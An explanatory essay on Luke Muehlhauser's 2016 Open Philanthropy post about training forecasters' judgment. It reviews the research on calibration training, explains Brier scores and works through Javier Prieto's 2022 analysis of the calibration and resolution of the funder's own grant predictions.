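# Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 post on forecasting and calibration at Open Philanthropy

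## What did the 2016 post propose, and why would a funder want it?

*Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016) is a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker. He argues that a funder who relies on subjective judgment should practise that judgment, state it in probabilities and check it afterwards. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It was part of GiveWell until June 2017 and announced its present name in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025). Muehlhauser had moved to GiveWell in June 2015 (*A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, 2015) after running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with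 the risks of advanced AI. By October 2016 he was the main person responsible for improving forecasting at Open Philanthropy.

Muehlhauser started from the premise that grant decisions depend on things nobody can look up: how good a body of evidence is, what a grantee is capable of, and what will happen with the grant and would happen without it. Staff were already making numerical estimates of some of these. He cited a 20% chance that a criminal justice campaign would succeed and a 10% chance that a certain AI technology would arrive within 20 years.

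The 20% came from a $900,000 grant in December 2015 for a campaign to close the Rikers Island jail complex in New York. Open Philanthropy's write-up of the grant reported that its programme officer, Chloe Cockburn, saw a 70% chance that the city's leaders would commit to closure and outline a plan. Staff thought actual closure was less likely, so they used 20% as an "operational estimate" of success, though they said they had little confidence in it. They assumed that success would mean 5,000 fewer people in jail over ten years, or 50,000 person-years in jail avoided. A 20% chance of that is worth 10,000 person-years, which works out to $300 each at an expected cost of $3 million. If the chance were 10%, each would cost $600.

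The AI figure came from Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He held the 10% figure with "moderate robustness" and only 1% with high robustness. He wrote that if he had thought the probability negligible, AI would have remained a focus area but with a lower priority.

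### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

One outcome cannot show whether a 20% forecast was good, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. A funder can check a large batch of forecasts, starting with calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches frequency. About 70% of the things to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70% chance happen. Muehlhauser wrote that most people without training are overconfident, so statements they make with 90% confidence might be true only 70% of the time. The remedy he favoured most was calibration training, in which people assign probabilities to hundreds of factual statements, see which were true, and find patterns to correct. Someone who is right only 65% of the time when feeling 80% sure can learn to report that feeling as 65%. Muehlhauser thought a few hours of training would be enough.

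But calibration alone is easy to achieve. If half the statements in a list are true, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by answering "50%" to every one. A good forecaster also needs resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what does not.

The Brier score combines both in one number. It is the average squared gap between each forecast's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better. Suppose three people forecast the same ten grants, five of which succeed. Ada says 50% every time. Ben gives 80% to five grants, of which four succeed, and 20% to the other five, of which one succeeds. Cleo sorts the grants as Ben does but says 100% and 0% instead of 80% and 20%.

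| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% on five, 20% on five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cleo | 100% on five, 0% on five | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

In a footnote, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives a formula that relates the columns. The Brier score equals miscalibration minus resolution plus b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of predicted events that happened. Here b is one half, so the last term is 0.25. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between that frequency and the base rate.

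Ada and Ben are equally well calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts would help anyone choose among the ten grants. Cleo knows as much as Ben and loses points only because she is overconfident, so calibration training could bring her level with him. It couldn't help Ada, who would have to learn more about the grants. Muehlhauser tentatively believed that calibration training mostly improves calibration and that knowledge of the field mostly improves resolution.

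The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 90% and 0.30 by saying 100%.

Whether a score is good depends on how predictable the questions are. In *Superforecasting* (2015), which Muehlhauser quoted, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner warn that a forecaster in Phoenix, Arizona, who mindlessly predicts hot sun every day in June will score close to 0. Ben's 0.16 is respectable when half the grants succeed. If nine in ten succeeded, anyone could score 0.09 by predicting 90% each time.

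In the same footnote, Muehlhauser mixes two versions of the Brier score. He wrote that the score runs from 0 to 1, then quoted Tetlock and Gardner, who put random guessing at 0.5. That figure comes from a version that runs from 0 to 2. On the 0-to-1 scale, always saying 50% scores 0.25. *The Brier Score* (2023), an introduction to the measure, explains that the scale doubles because a 70% forecast of rain is also a 30% forecast of no rain, and the 0-to-2 version counts the error on both. If it rains, the forecast scores 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale and 0.18 on the 0-to-2 scale. Prieto notes that Tetlock's group uses the 0-to-2 scale, while Open Philanthropy's own figures use the 0-to-1 scale. Tetlock and Gardner describe a score of 0.2 as a lot better than guessing, which is true on their scale, but a funder who scores 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale has done only 0.05 better than always saying 50%.

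### The advice and the activities

Beyond calibration training, Muehlhauser listed eight items that had at least some academic support. He warned that he had only skimmed the studies and had chosen the items as much by intuition as by evidence. Four are habits for individual forecasters: training in probabilistic reasoning, looking for alternative explanations, breaking a problem into parts that are easier to estimate, and learning a lot about the subject. Three are for the organisation. It can reward accuracy, though in many fields the rewards for sounding confident or showing loyalty to the group are stronger. It can combine several people's estimates, sometimes "extremizing" the result, which means pushing the average towards 0% or 100% because each person holds only part of the available information. It might also run prediction markets, in which people trade on outcomes, though Muehlhauser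 had not yet studied how well these perform. The remaining item describes good forecasters, who tend to have domain knowledge and high general cognitive ability, to think open-mindedly and to distrust grand theories.

Muehlhauser's impression was that decision-makers who lack good models or data, and so must rely on judgment, work on the accuracy of that judgment "somewhat rarely, in most industries". This excludes groups such as banks and sports teams, which build elaborate quantitative models. He said that good evidence was hard to get, and gave an incomplete list of examples, including the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which had trained its geologists in calibration. His claim is plausible, but nobody had done a survey.

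The post ends with a list of efforts at Open Philanthropy and GiveWell that Muehlhauser described as "ongoing, under development, or under consideration". The two organisations had hired developers to build a calibration training app for staff and the public. They urged staff to test themselves on public forecasting sites, such as the prediction market PredictIt and the tournament platform Good Judgment Open, and a few had done so. They had begun attaching probabilities to grants, with some of the probabilities published and others kept private. They also planned to try sessions with a "forecast facilitator", someone practised at getting people to make informative forecasts about their own work.

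Attaching probabilities to grants was the activity closest to the funder's business, and it was then only months old. *Internal Forecasts* says that Open Philanthropy began doing this in early 2016 to make explicit the predictions behind its decisions and later check how accurate they were. One example Muehlhauser linked to was a $500,000 grant to Tetlock. *University of Pennsylvania — Philip Tetlock on Forecasting* records a single forecast for that grant. Tetlock was planning an "Alpha Pundit Challenge", which would turn prominent commentators' vague predictions into numerical ones, and Open Philanthropy staff gave a 50% chance that this project "or something like it" would have converted at least five more predictions by 31 December 2016. The count and the deadline make the forecast checkable, although "something like it" leaves room for argument. At 50%, either outcome would give the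 same score of 0.25.

Muehlhauser conceded that checking the predictions was the weak point. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was so far "simply encouraging predictions without putting much effort into ensuring their later measurability". That is a large gap in a scheme meant to measure accuracy later, because a prediction with no deadline can never be proven false, and loose wording lets the person who made the prediction score it generously.

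The facilitator Muehlhauser had in mind would help staff make their own forecasts. He announced no plan to hire superforecasters, the most accurate participants in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, though summaries of the post often add this to his list. He did cite the finding that superforecasters' combined forecasts beat those of professional intelligence analysts. Tetlock did want to hire superforecasters in 2016, for the projects that the grant was to support.

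### What Tetlock had suggested

Seven months before the post, Tetlock talked with Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and another research analyst, Helen Toner, about how Open Philanthropy could forecast better. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), contain several ideas more demanding than anything on the October list.

One proposal was to pay an outside forecaster as a benchmark. If Open Philanthropy's specialists could not out-predict a smart generalist in their own fields, they would know they had a lot of room to improve. The test would be cheap, and specialists ought to pass it, because insiders had typically done better than outside generalists in workshops run by Good Judgment, the forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's tournaments. A Brier score also needs a comparison, and the outside forecaster would provide one on the same questions.

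Tetlock suggested using a "Bayesian question cluster" for long-range questions. Nobody can score a 20-year forecast for a long time, but staff can ask what they would expect to see in the next year or two if the world were on the path they anticipate. His example was AI advancing quickly enough to disrupt labour markets, with signs such as driverless Ubers by the end of 2017. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance of AI advancing that quickly, and that driverless taxis are 60% likely by a certain date if it does and 20% likely if it doesn't. If the taxis appear by then, the chance of rapid progress rises to 25%; if they do not, it falls to about 5%. Staff can also score their forecast of each sign within a year or two. However, the 60% and the 20% are also judgments, and nobody can check them directly.

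For group decisions, Tetlock recommended a version of the Delphi method. Each member anonymously submits a probability and an explanation, the group discusses them, and everyone estimates again. Anonymity keeps status and groupthink from determining the answer. Tetlock estimated the gain in accuracy at about 10%. Where people disagreed widely, such as over when strong AI would arrive, he proposed that each side name checkable indicators it expected to predict better than its opponents. He also wanted staff to practise on questions close to their own work that would resolve within six months, and some within one month, so that they got feedback early.

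The October list includes the calibration software, which Open Philanthropy was already considering in March and Tetlock thought could be valuable. The outside benchmark, the question clusters and the anonymous rounds are not on it.

### The later case for recording predictions

In 2016 Muehlhauser gave a modest reason for putting probabilities on grants: staff could measure their accuracy later and perhaps improve with experience. He set out a fuller case afterwards in an internal document, which Prieto quotes in the first footnote of the 2022 report. It has four reasons, and none of them should be read back into the original post as a finished argument:

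1. Making and checking numerical forecasts may improve accuracy over time, and better accuracy should in theory lead to better grants.
2. Numbers communicate more clearly. An investigator who tells a decision-maker that a milestone "seems likely" could mean 55% or 90%.
3. A written forecast preserves what the funder expected of a grantee at the start, which people otherwise forget, and so gives a fair standard for judging how the grantee did.
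4. The effect of a grant is often very hard to measure. A funder that cannot tell whether its money caused a success can at least find out whether its predictions came true about as often as it said they would.

Of the benefits, only greater accuracy depends on staff improving with practice. An investigator who never improves still communicates more clearly with a number and has a record of what the grantee was supposed to achieve. The argument that forecasts help because impact is hard to measure needs more caution, since it replaces what a funder cares about with something it can measure. Staff could correctly predict every milestone of a grant that did no good.

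## How good was the evidence that judgment can be trained?

Muehlhauser admitted that he had only skimmed many of the studies on training judgment, and he suspected that some would prove "deeply flawed and unconvincing" on closer examination. The best of them, a large randomised experiment, tested a lesson in probabilistic reasoning. The evidence was weaker for calibration training, the remedy he favoured most.

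### Practice on general knowledge

In a classic exercise published in 1980, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had participants answer general knowledge questions in sessions of 200 and give a probability with each answer. After each session, participants discussed a summary of their results with the experimenter. Most were poorly calibrated at first, and all of those improved substantially. The whole gain came between the first and second rounds of feedback, although they went through eleven sessions. The first session took about an hour, plus 45 minutes of instruction.

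An immediate gain with no further improvement looks more like a single correction ("be less sure") than a skill that grows with practice. The correction can also be much too small. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard MBA students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the correct answer. Before feedback, 41% of the correct answers fell outside the ranges. After one round of feedback, 23% still did, when only 2% should have.

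Muehlhauser had also attended a webinar run by Hubbard Decision Research, a training company, where two newcomers began "grossly overconfident" and were perfectly calibrated on the last set of questions. He found this inspiring, but results from two people on one set of questions are weak evidence. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the answer only 75% of the time still has a 23% chance of getting 17 or more of 20 questions right, and so appearing well calibrated.

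The company's founder, Douglas Hubbard, had much more data. He had trained over 1,000 people since 2001 and reported that 80% of them were ideally calibrated by the fifth exercise of a half-day workshop, after allowing for luck. Another 10% improved less than that, and 10% did not improve. Hubbard sells the training, and his figures are based on scores on his own tests on the day of the workshop.

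Kelly and Mandel (2024) later ran an independent test, reported in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. They put 70 Canadian intelligence analysts through the online version of Hubbard's course, which takes three to four hours. Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true/false questions and gave 20 ranges with 90% confidence, all about the populations of large cities. The study had no untrained comparison group.

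The analysts started out overconfident on the ranges and underconfident on the true/false questions. The course improved the ranges but made the true/false answers even more underconfident. Averaged over both tasks, overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but the final average was that low because the two errors cancelled. The analysts who improved most on one task did not tend to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly lowered the analysts' confidence and had not made them better at telling when they were likely to be right.

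The content of the course makes that plausible. One technique, the equivalent bet, can raise or lower a trainee's confidence. Trainees choose between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to their stated confidence. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower their confidence, and if they prefer their answer, they should raise it. The other techniques mostly lower confidence. Trainees learn to start with extremely wide ranges, then to assume that their answer is wrong and explain why.

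So the value of a course that lowers confidence depends on whether people were overconfident before taking it. Muehlhauser assumed they were, which is the usual finding, but Mandel and a colleague had earlier examined over 2,000 real forecasts by intelligence analysts and found them underconfident. A funder would do well to check its own staff's forecasts before paying for such a course.

### From trivia to real work

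Calibration training is useful to a funder only if it improves staff's judgments at work, not just their estimates of things like city populations. Muehlhauser's main example of this was Royal Dutch Shell, whose geologists had been giving a 40% chance of oil to sites that yielded it less than 20% of the time. Shell gave them files on past sites with the results removed. They estimated the chance of oil at each site and then learned what the drillers had found. After this training, about 30% of the sites to which the geologists gave a 30% chance produced oil, according to a book by the decision researchers Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker.

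The geologists' success story is second-hand and has no control group. Even if it is accurate, it is little evidence about training on trivia, because the geologists practised on cases from their own job. They also had many similar past cases to learn from, unlike a grantmaker who backs a few unusual projects a year.

Hubbard ran a more direct test in 1997. He trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, a firm that sold research on the IT industry. He then gave them 20 statements about the industry, such as that Intel would release a certain chip by 1 June, and asked whether each was true and how confident they were. Sixteen of the firm's clients, all chief information officers, got the same list without training. The analysts were close to perfectly calibrated, and the clients were very overconfident.

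Muehlhauser noted that he had not seen the details and that Hubbard had not assigned the training at random. The lack of random assignment is a serious problem because the analysts predicted the industry for a living and their employer had already begun giving odds, so they might have beaten the clients without any training. All 32 participants also answered the same 20 questions, so a few surprises in the industry that spring could have shifted everyone's results together.

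*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) provides somewhat better evidence. The researchers ran a forecasting tournament on American college football with 153 business school students, who made 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of their training took under 30 minutes and modestly reduced overconfidence. They call the study exploratory, and they compared students by matching them on measured characteristics, which cannot rule out unmeasured differences. I take it as a sign that some transfer is possible and that the effect is small.

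### An hour of training in a forecasting tournament

Muehlhauser called one study "especially compelling", and it is the most compelling evidence he cited. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports on four years of the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a series of tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Each year, volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took no more than an hour.

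| Year | Group | Forecasters | Brier score (0 to 2) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untrained | 152 | 0.42 | |
| 1 | Probability training | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario training | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Untrained | 194 | 0.39 | |
| 2 | Trained | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | Untrained | 116 | 0.34 | |
| 3 | Trained | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | Untrained | 131 | 0.38 | |
| 4 | Trained | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

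For yes-or-no questions, halving these scores puts them on the 0-to-1 scale. The first-year gain was modest, from about 0.21 to 0.19 on that scale, but the training took only an hour.

Muehlhauser's footnote appears to show untrained forecasters doing better in the fourth year because it quotes an error in the original article. In their text, Chang and colleagues swapped the labels of the two groups, giving 131 trained forecasters an average standardised score of −0.01 and 102 untrained ones −0.08, where lower is better. Their table correctly labels the 102 forecasters who scored −0.08 as trained.

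Unlike Hubbard's calibration practice, the training taught people to consider how often similar events had happened before, update on new evidence, average independent estimates and watch for common biases. In the fourth year, trained forecasters reported which principles they had used. Using comparison classes, meaning sets of similar past events, was correlated with better scores, but using the lessons about political power and institutions was not. People chose which principle to apply to which question, so the correlation doesn't establish that comparison classes improved the scores. It does suggest that a grantmaker might gain more from asking how similar grants turned out than from answering another set of trivia questions.

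Two other findings are less encouraging for a funder that hopes to learn from experience. Returning forecasters did not do significantly better merely because they had taken part before. And in the first and third years, training helped partly by leading people to make more forecasts per question, which mostly means revising them. Someone who writes down a prediction when making a grant and never revises it would miss that part of the benefit.

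The analysis also excluded everyone who had answered 30 or fewer questions. If training changed who dropped out, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) raise a different doubt in *Individual foresight*, a reanalysis of the project's data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. They point out that the tournament's Brier score begins counting only when a person makes a first forecast, which rewards waiting. For example, if a question stays open for 100 days and ends in "yes", a forecaster who says 70% for 90 days and 95% for the last ten averages 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale. Another who says nothing until day 91 and then gives 95% scores 0.003.

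When Schuler and colleagues used scores that also account for timing, the association between training and accuracy disappeared. They suggest that training may have delayed people's first forecasts. Their statistical threshold was very strict, so they could have missed a small benefit, and I don't think the result overturns the original experiment. But it matters for grants, because a funder has to forecast at the start, when it knows the least. If trained forecasters did better partly by waiting, that advantage would not carry over to grantmaking.

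### Feedback on confidence and knowledge of the subject

Muehlhauser believed that calibration training mostly helps calibration and that knowledge of a field mostly helps resolution. He based this largely on an experiment by Eric Stone and Ryan Opel (2000), who gave people two kinds of feedback on a slide-judging task. Feedback on performance, which showed people how well their confidence matched their results, improved calibration. Information about the subject improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but also made them more overconfident on the easy slides.

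An older experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff shows why the two effects are hard to separate. They taught people to tell European from American handwriting by showing them samples. Trained participants got 71% right and untrained ones 51%, hardly better than guessing. Calibration improved too, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed this to the questions having become easier. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so learning the subject can change their calibration even if they judge their own confidence the same way as before. The Canadian analysts answered about 80% of their true/false questions correctly before training, so this effect may account for some of their underconfidence.

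Muehlhauser described the support for the distinction as weak. Mellers et al. (2014), who analysed the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, found that its probability training improved both calibration and resolution, possibly because the training included ways of thinking about the events themselves.

The distinction still matters a good deal to a funder. Once it has a record of its staff's forecasts, it can correct for their overconfidence, but this doesn't make up for what the staff don't know about the grants. The weakness that later showed up in Open Philanthropy's own predictions was low resolution.

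### Did amateurs beat the intelligence analysts?

The post also repeats a famous result from the IARPA tournaments, that the combined forecasts of the best amateurs were more accurate than those of professional analysts with access to classified information. In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research re-examined this claim in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. The result came from comparing the analysts' internal prediction market with the Good Judgment Project's best algorithm for pooling amateurs' individual forecasts. When amateurs traded on their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts.

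So the usual comparison doesn't separate the effect of the people from the effect of the method used to combine their forecasts, and at least part of the amateurs' lead came from the method. Figures Muehlhauser quoted from Tetlock and Gardner also suggest this. Among the project's own forecasters, teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, and Tetlock and Gardner accepted that the markets might have done better with real money and more traders.

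Arb's challenge doesn't affect the training experiment, which compared amateurs with other amateurs. It is also still impressive that amateurs roughly matched analysts without seeing classified information, and the pooled forecasts were more accurate than the analysts' market. The challenge weakens the case for replacing specialists with talented outsiders, but it strengthens the case for pooling forecasts, which a funder could do with its existing staff.

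### What became of the calibration app

In mid-2016, Open Philanthropy hired Spark Wave, a company led by the mathematician Spencer Greenberg, to build its training app. It released the app, Calibrate Your Judgment, to the public in December 2018. Muehlhauser (2018) wrote in *Reflections on the Development of "Calibrate Your Judgment"* that the job had taken far more effort than expected. Computer-generated questions were less engaging than real-world ones, and most of the thousands of licensed trivia questions were probably too easy or too hard for most users. The app was never a priority for either organisation, and work on it often stopped for weeks.

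Users answer a question, say how confident they are and immediately receive points. They can also see a graph of how often they are right at each level of confidence. In *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, Greenberg (2018) explains why he did not use the standard quadratic scoring rule. Under that rule, a person who is 60% confident in a wrong answer still gains 0.28 points, which confused users in testing. He wanted users to gain points for right answers and lose them for wrong ones, with larger gains and losses for greater confidence. He also wanted an answer given with 50% confidence to score zero, and a limit on how many points a user could lose on one answer. He speculated that people would learn faster if they could understand each score within seconds, much as a dog learns faster from an immediate reward.

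*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments on this kind of feedback, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the larger of two cities and stated their confidence. One group got no feedback, another learned whether each answer was right, and a third also saw Greenberg's score after each answer and a summary of their over- or underconfidence after each block of questions. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

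That result counts against the app's central idea, although Martin and Mandel used only one type of question and did not test the app as a whole. They note that the methods known to work usually involve intensive sessions with an experienced facilitator, which is closer to what Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did. Muehlhauser gave no figures on whether the app's users had become better calibrated.

He suggested improvements, including questions about current events and forecasts of future ones. *Quantified Intuitions*, a later training site from the organisation Sage, offers a calibration app and "pastcasting", in which people forecast past events without knowing how they turned out. Pastcasting is much closer to how Shell trained its geologists.

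## How accurate have funders' predictions about their grants been?

By 2022, Open Philanthropy had enough scored predictions to check how well its staff forecast the outcomes of their own grants. Javier Prieto analyzed the predictions and found that they were fairly well calibrated but had low resolution, so they did little to distinguish events that would happen from events that would not.

### From a grant write-up to a chart

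Grant investigators at Open Philanthropy wrote an internal case for each grant, with an optional table for predictions. The form suggested looking through the write-up for "expectations or worries" that could be turned into predictions. The slides *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) give the example of a 40% chance that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a research centre at Oxford, would run a workshop on forecasting existential risks by 1 July 2022. Prieto may have made up this example for his audience, since he was speaking at a GPI workshop on that subject.

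After approving a grant, Open Philanthropy recorded the predictions about it in a database. The investigator later marked each one true, false or "not assessed", usually when considering whether to renew the grant, or after the deadline if there was no renewal. The GPI prediction was true, with a Brier score of 0.36, and the comment next to it read "I'm here!"

The result then counted towards the investigator's calibration chart, which grouped predictions by confidence. A 40% prediction, for example, went in the 35% to 45% group. For each group, one dot showed the share of predictions that came true and another showed their average confidence, so the two dots would nearly coincide if the investigator was well calibrated. A line showed the uncertainty in the share that came true. If four of ten predictions in a group came true, the line would run from about 20% to 65%, which is too wide to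 detect anything except gross miscalibration. Write-ups had three to eight predictions each, spread over the whole range of confidence, so an investigator would need dozens of grants to learn much from a personal chart.

### Good calibration, low resolution

By 16 March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions, about one for every $1 million granted. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had scored 743 as true or false. Some predictions were about events in the world, such as a 20% chance that a COVID-19 vaccine would go through a trial that deliberately infects volunteers. Others were about a grantee's hiring, or about what Open Philanthropy would want, such as an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant.

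The mean Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The median was 0.160, so half the predictions gave at least a 60% chance to what happened. The mean is worse than the median because confident mistakes score very badly. For example, someone who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81.

Prieto published the number of true and false predictions at each confidence level. The last column below, calculated from his figures, is the number of predictions in each group multiplied by the squared difference between the share that came true and the base rate.

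| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share true | Weighted squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% | 7.06 |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% | 3.20 |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% | 4.21 |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% | 0.78 |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% | 1.58 |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% | 2.82 |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% | 2.96 |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% | 4.07 |
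| 90–100% | 8 | 5 | 63% | 0.10 |
| All | 743 | 382 | 51% | 27.28 |

The base rate is 382 out of 743, or 0.514. In the lowest group, 5 of 44 predictions came true, a share of 0.114. That is 0.400 below the base rate, which gives 0.160 when squared and 7.06 when multiplied by 44. The ten groups add up to 27.28 before rounding, and dividing by 743 gives a resolution of 0.037. The uncertainty in the events themselves is 0.514 × 0.486, or 0.250. Prieto's figure for miscalibration is 0.004, so the Brier score is:

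0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

A miscalibration of 0.004 is good, equivalent to a gap of about 6 percentage points between the probabilities staff gave and how often the predicted events happened. Resolution was about 15% of the maximum possible 0.25. If a decision-maker knew only that about half of all predictions come true, hearing the investigator's probability would typically move their estimate by about 19 points, to roughly 70% or 32%. This is useful, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any particular milestone.

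More than half of the resolution came from 127 confident predictions, those in the two lowest groups and the 80–90% group. The 251 predictions between 40% and 60%, a third of the total, contributed only 8%.

Muehlhauser's explanation drew on his earlier distinction about training, that reflection can be enough for good calibration but resolution takes knowledge of the question. Investigators rarely gathered and weighed information for a forecast in much detail, and they made most forecasts in "seconds or minutes". Prieto was unsure whether spending more time on them would be worthwhile, since investigators had many other responsibilities and calibration is useful by itself.

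A reader commenting on Open Philanthropy's Effective Altruism Forum version of the post suggested another explanation, that investigators may have chosen the questions they were least sure about. Prieto agreed that this was possible. If so, the low resolution partly reflects sensible choices, because adding questions with obvious answers would improve the score without telling anyone anything new. Open Philanthropy could test Muehlhauser's explanation by having investigators spend an hour on each of a random sample of their predictions, but Prieto reported no such experiment.

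Comparisons with other forecasters are also inconclusive. Untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21 on the same scale, and the community on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, averaged 0.150 in May 2022. Both groups answered very different questions and could revise their forecasts as news came in, while Open Philanthropy's investigators forecast each question only once.

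Longer-range predictions were about as accurate as shorter-range ones. About half of all predictions looked no more than two years ahead, and 13% looked at least four years ahead. Prieto thought investigators might be avoiding long-range questions that looked too hard. Evidence from other platforms fits this explanation. Accuracy fell as the time horizon grew in the Good Judgment Project, where other people set the questions, but rose on PredictionBook, where users choose their own. So the result is not a reason to trust funders' long-range forecasts in general.

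Prieto's slides also said that staff did not seem to be getting more accurate over time. The staff and the questions both changed over those years, which could hide some improvement, but the finding is disappointing for anyone who hoped that keeping score alone would make people better forecasters.

### Were staff overconfident?

Prieto's main finding on calibration was that staff were overconfident when they made predictions with "90%+ confidence", since these came true only slightly more than half the time. He advised the typical predictor to be less bold when something felt almost certain.

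That finding rests on eight predictions, of which five came true. Prieto's method gives a 90% interval of roughly 35% to 83% for the true rate, so the whole range is below 90%. If each prediction had a 95% chance of coming true, the chance of five or fewer doing so would be less than 1%. However, this calculation treats the predictions as independent, and predictions about the same grant often fail together, so one troubled grant could account for all three failures.

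The label is also misleading because each group includes its upper limit but not its lower one. A prediction of exactly 90% therefore belongs to the 80–90% group, where 34 of 41 predictions came true. The finding applies only to predictions above 90%, which staff hardly ever made, so it gives them no reason to stop predicting 90%.

The evidence is better for mild overconfidence across the whole range. One forum commenter pointed out that events in the two lowest probability groups happened more often than staff predicted, while events in the three highest groups happened less often. Each error might be due to chance, but together they suggest overconfidence.

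Prieto replied with three checks. He first pooled the predictions into two groups, below and above 50%. Both groups leaned towards overconfidence, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out perfect calibration. He then calculated a measure used by Metaculus, on which a score between 0 and 1 indicates overconfidence, and got 0.175, though he did not know how to put a margin of error on it. Finally, he fitted a straight line to the calibration chart. The 95% interval for its slope was 0.772 to 0.996, whereas perfect calibration would give a slope of 1. He considered this the strongest evidence of the three.

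But the interval only just excludes 1, and Prieto fitted the line to ten points, one for each group. An ordinary regression gives the eight most extreme predictions as much weight as the 151 between 40% and 50%. Another commenter suggested treating each of the 743 predictions as a separate point, which would avoid this problem. Staff were probably somewhat overconfident, but their predictions needed only a small correction.

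The probabilities below 20% were too low, which simple optimism about grantees wouldn't explain. Only 2% of the predictions were about something bad happening, so optimistic staff should have given probabilities that were too high throughout. Prieto noted that calibration varied a lot between individuals, and a few very overconfident people could produce the same overall pattern even if most of their colleagues were well calibrated. He recommended that staff look at their own calibration charts before adjusting their predictions.

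### Choosing and scoring one's own questions

Investigators usually scored their own predictions, because they were in contact with the grantee and knew what had happened. Prieto acknowledged that they might unintentionally choose easy questions or interpret ambiguous outcomes in their own favour. Some questions were ambiguous. For example, one investigator gave a 70% chance that a project would identify "~100 geographically diverse advocates and groups", which leaves both the number and the diversity open to interpretation. A further problem is that an investigator who predicts that Open Philanthropy will want to renew a grant may also recommend the renewal.

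On the forum, a commenter worried that people would make predictions about the less important parts of a project, where being wrong matters less. Prieto had the opposite worry, that investigators might give an important question no more thought than a trivial one, because a mistake worsens their Brier score equally on both. Another commenter suggested that an investigator who wanted to sell a grant might inflate its chance of success.

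One remedy is to have someone else choose the questions. One commenter proposed that a colleague read the write-up and ask for predictions on the points that mattered most to the decision. Open Philanthropy was already trying something similar, but Prieto thought it would be hard to expand. Good questions about a grant require a lot of background, which investigators had little time to supply and which was mostly confidential. In his slides, he added that outsiders could damage the funder's relationship with grantees by pressing them too hard for results.

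These obstacles make it hard to bring in outsiders, but they matter less for colleagues. Another staff member could check a random sample of scores without contacting every grantee. That would at least show how often a second person disagreed with the investigator.

Of the 1,345 predictions that were due, 45% had no true or false result, and Prieto warned against treating the rest as a random sample. Of those without a result, 487 were overdue for scoring, mostly because investigators waited until a grant came up for renewal to score them. Staff had marked the other 115 "not assessed". Some of these were too vague to judge or would have taken too long to check, and others depended on a condition that never arose or a grant that never happened. If the overdue predictions turned out no better than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, the mean Brier score would rise from 0.217 to about 0.230,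 and nearly two fifths of the advantage over 0.25 would disappear.

Practice had improved in one respect since 2016, when Muehlhauser acknowledged that little effort was going into making predictions measurable. Only 57 of the 2,850 predictions (2%) had no end date.

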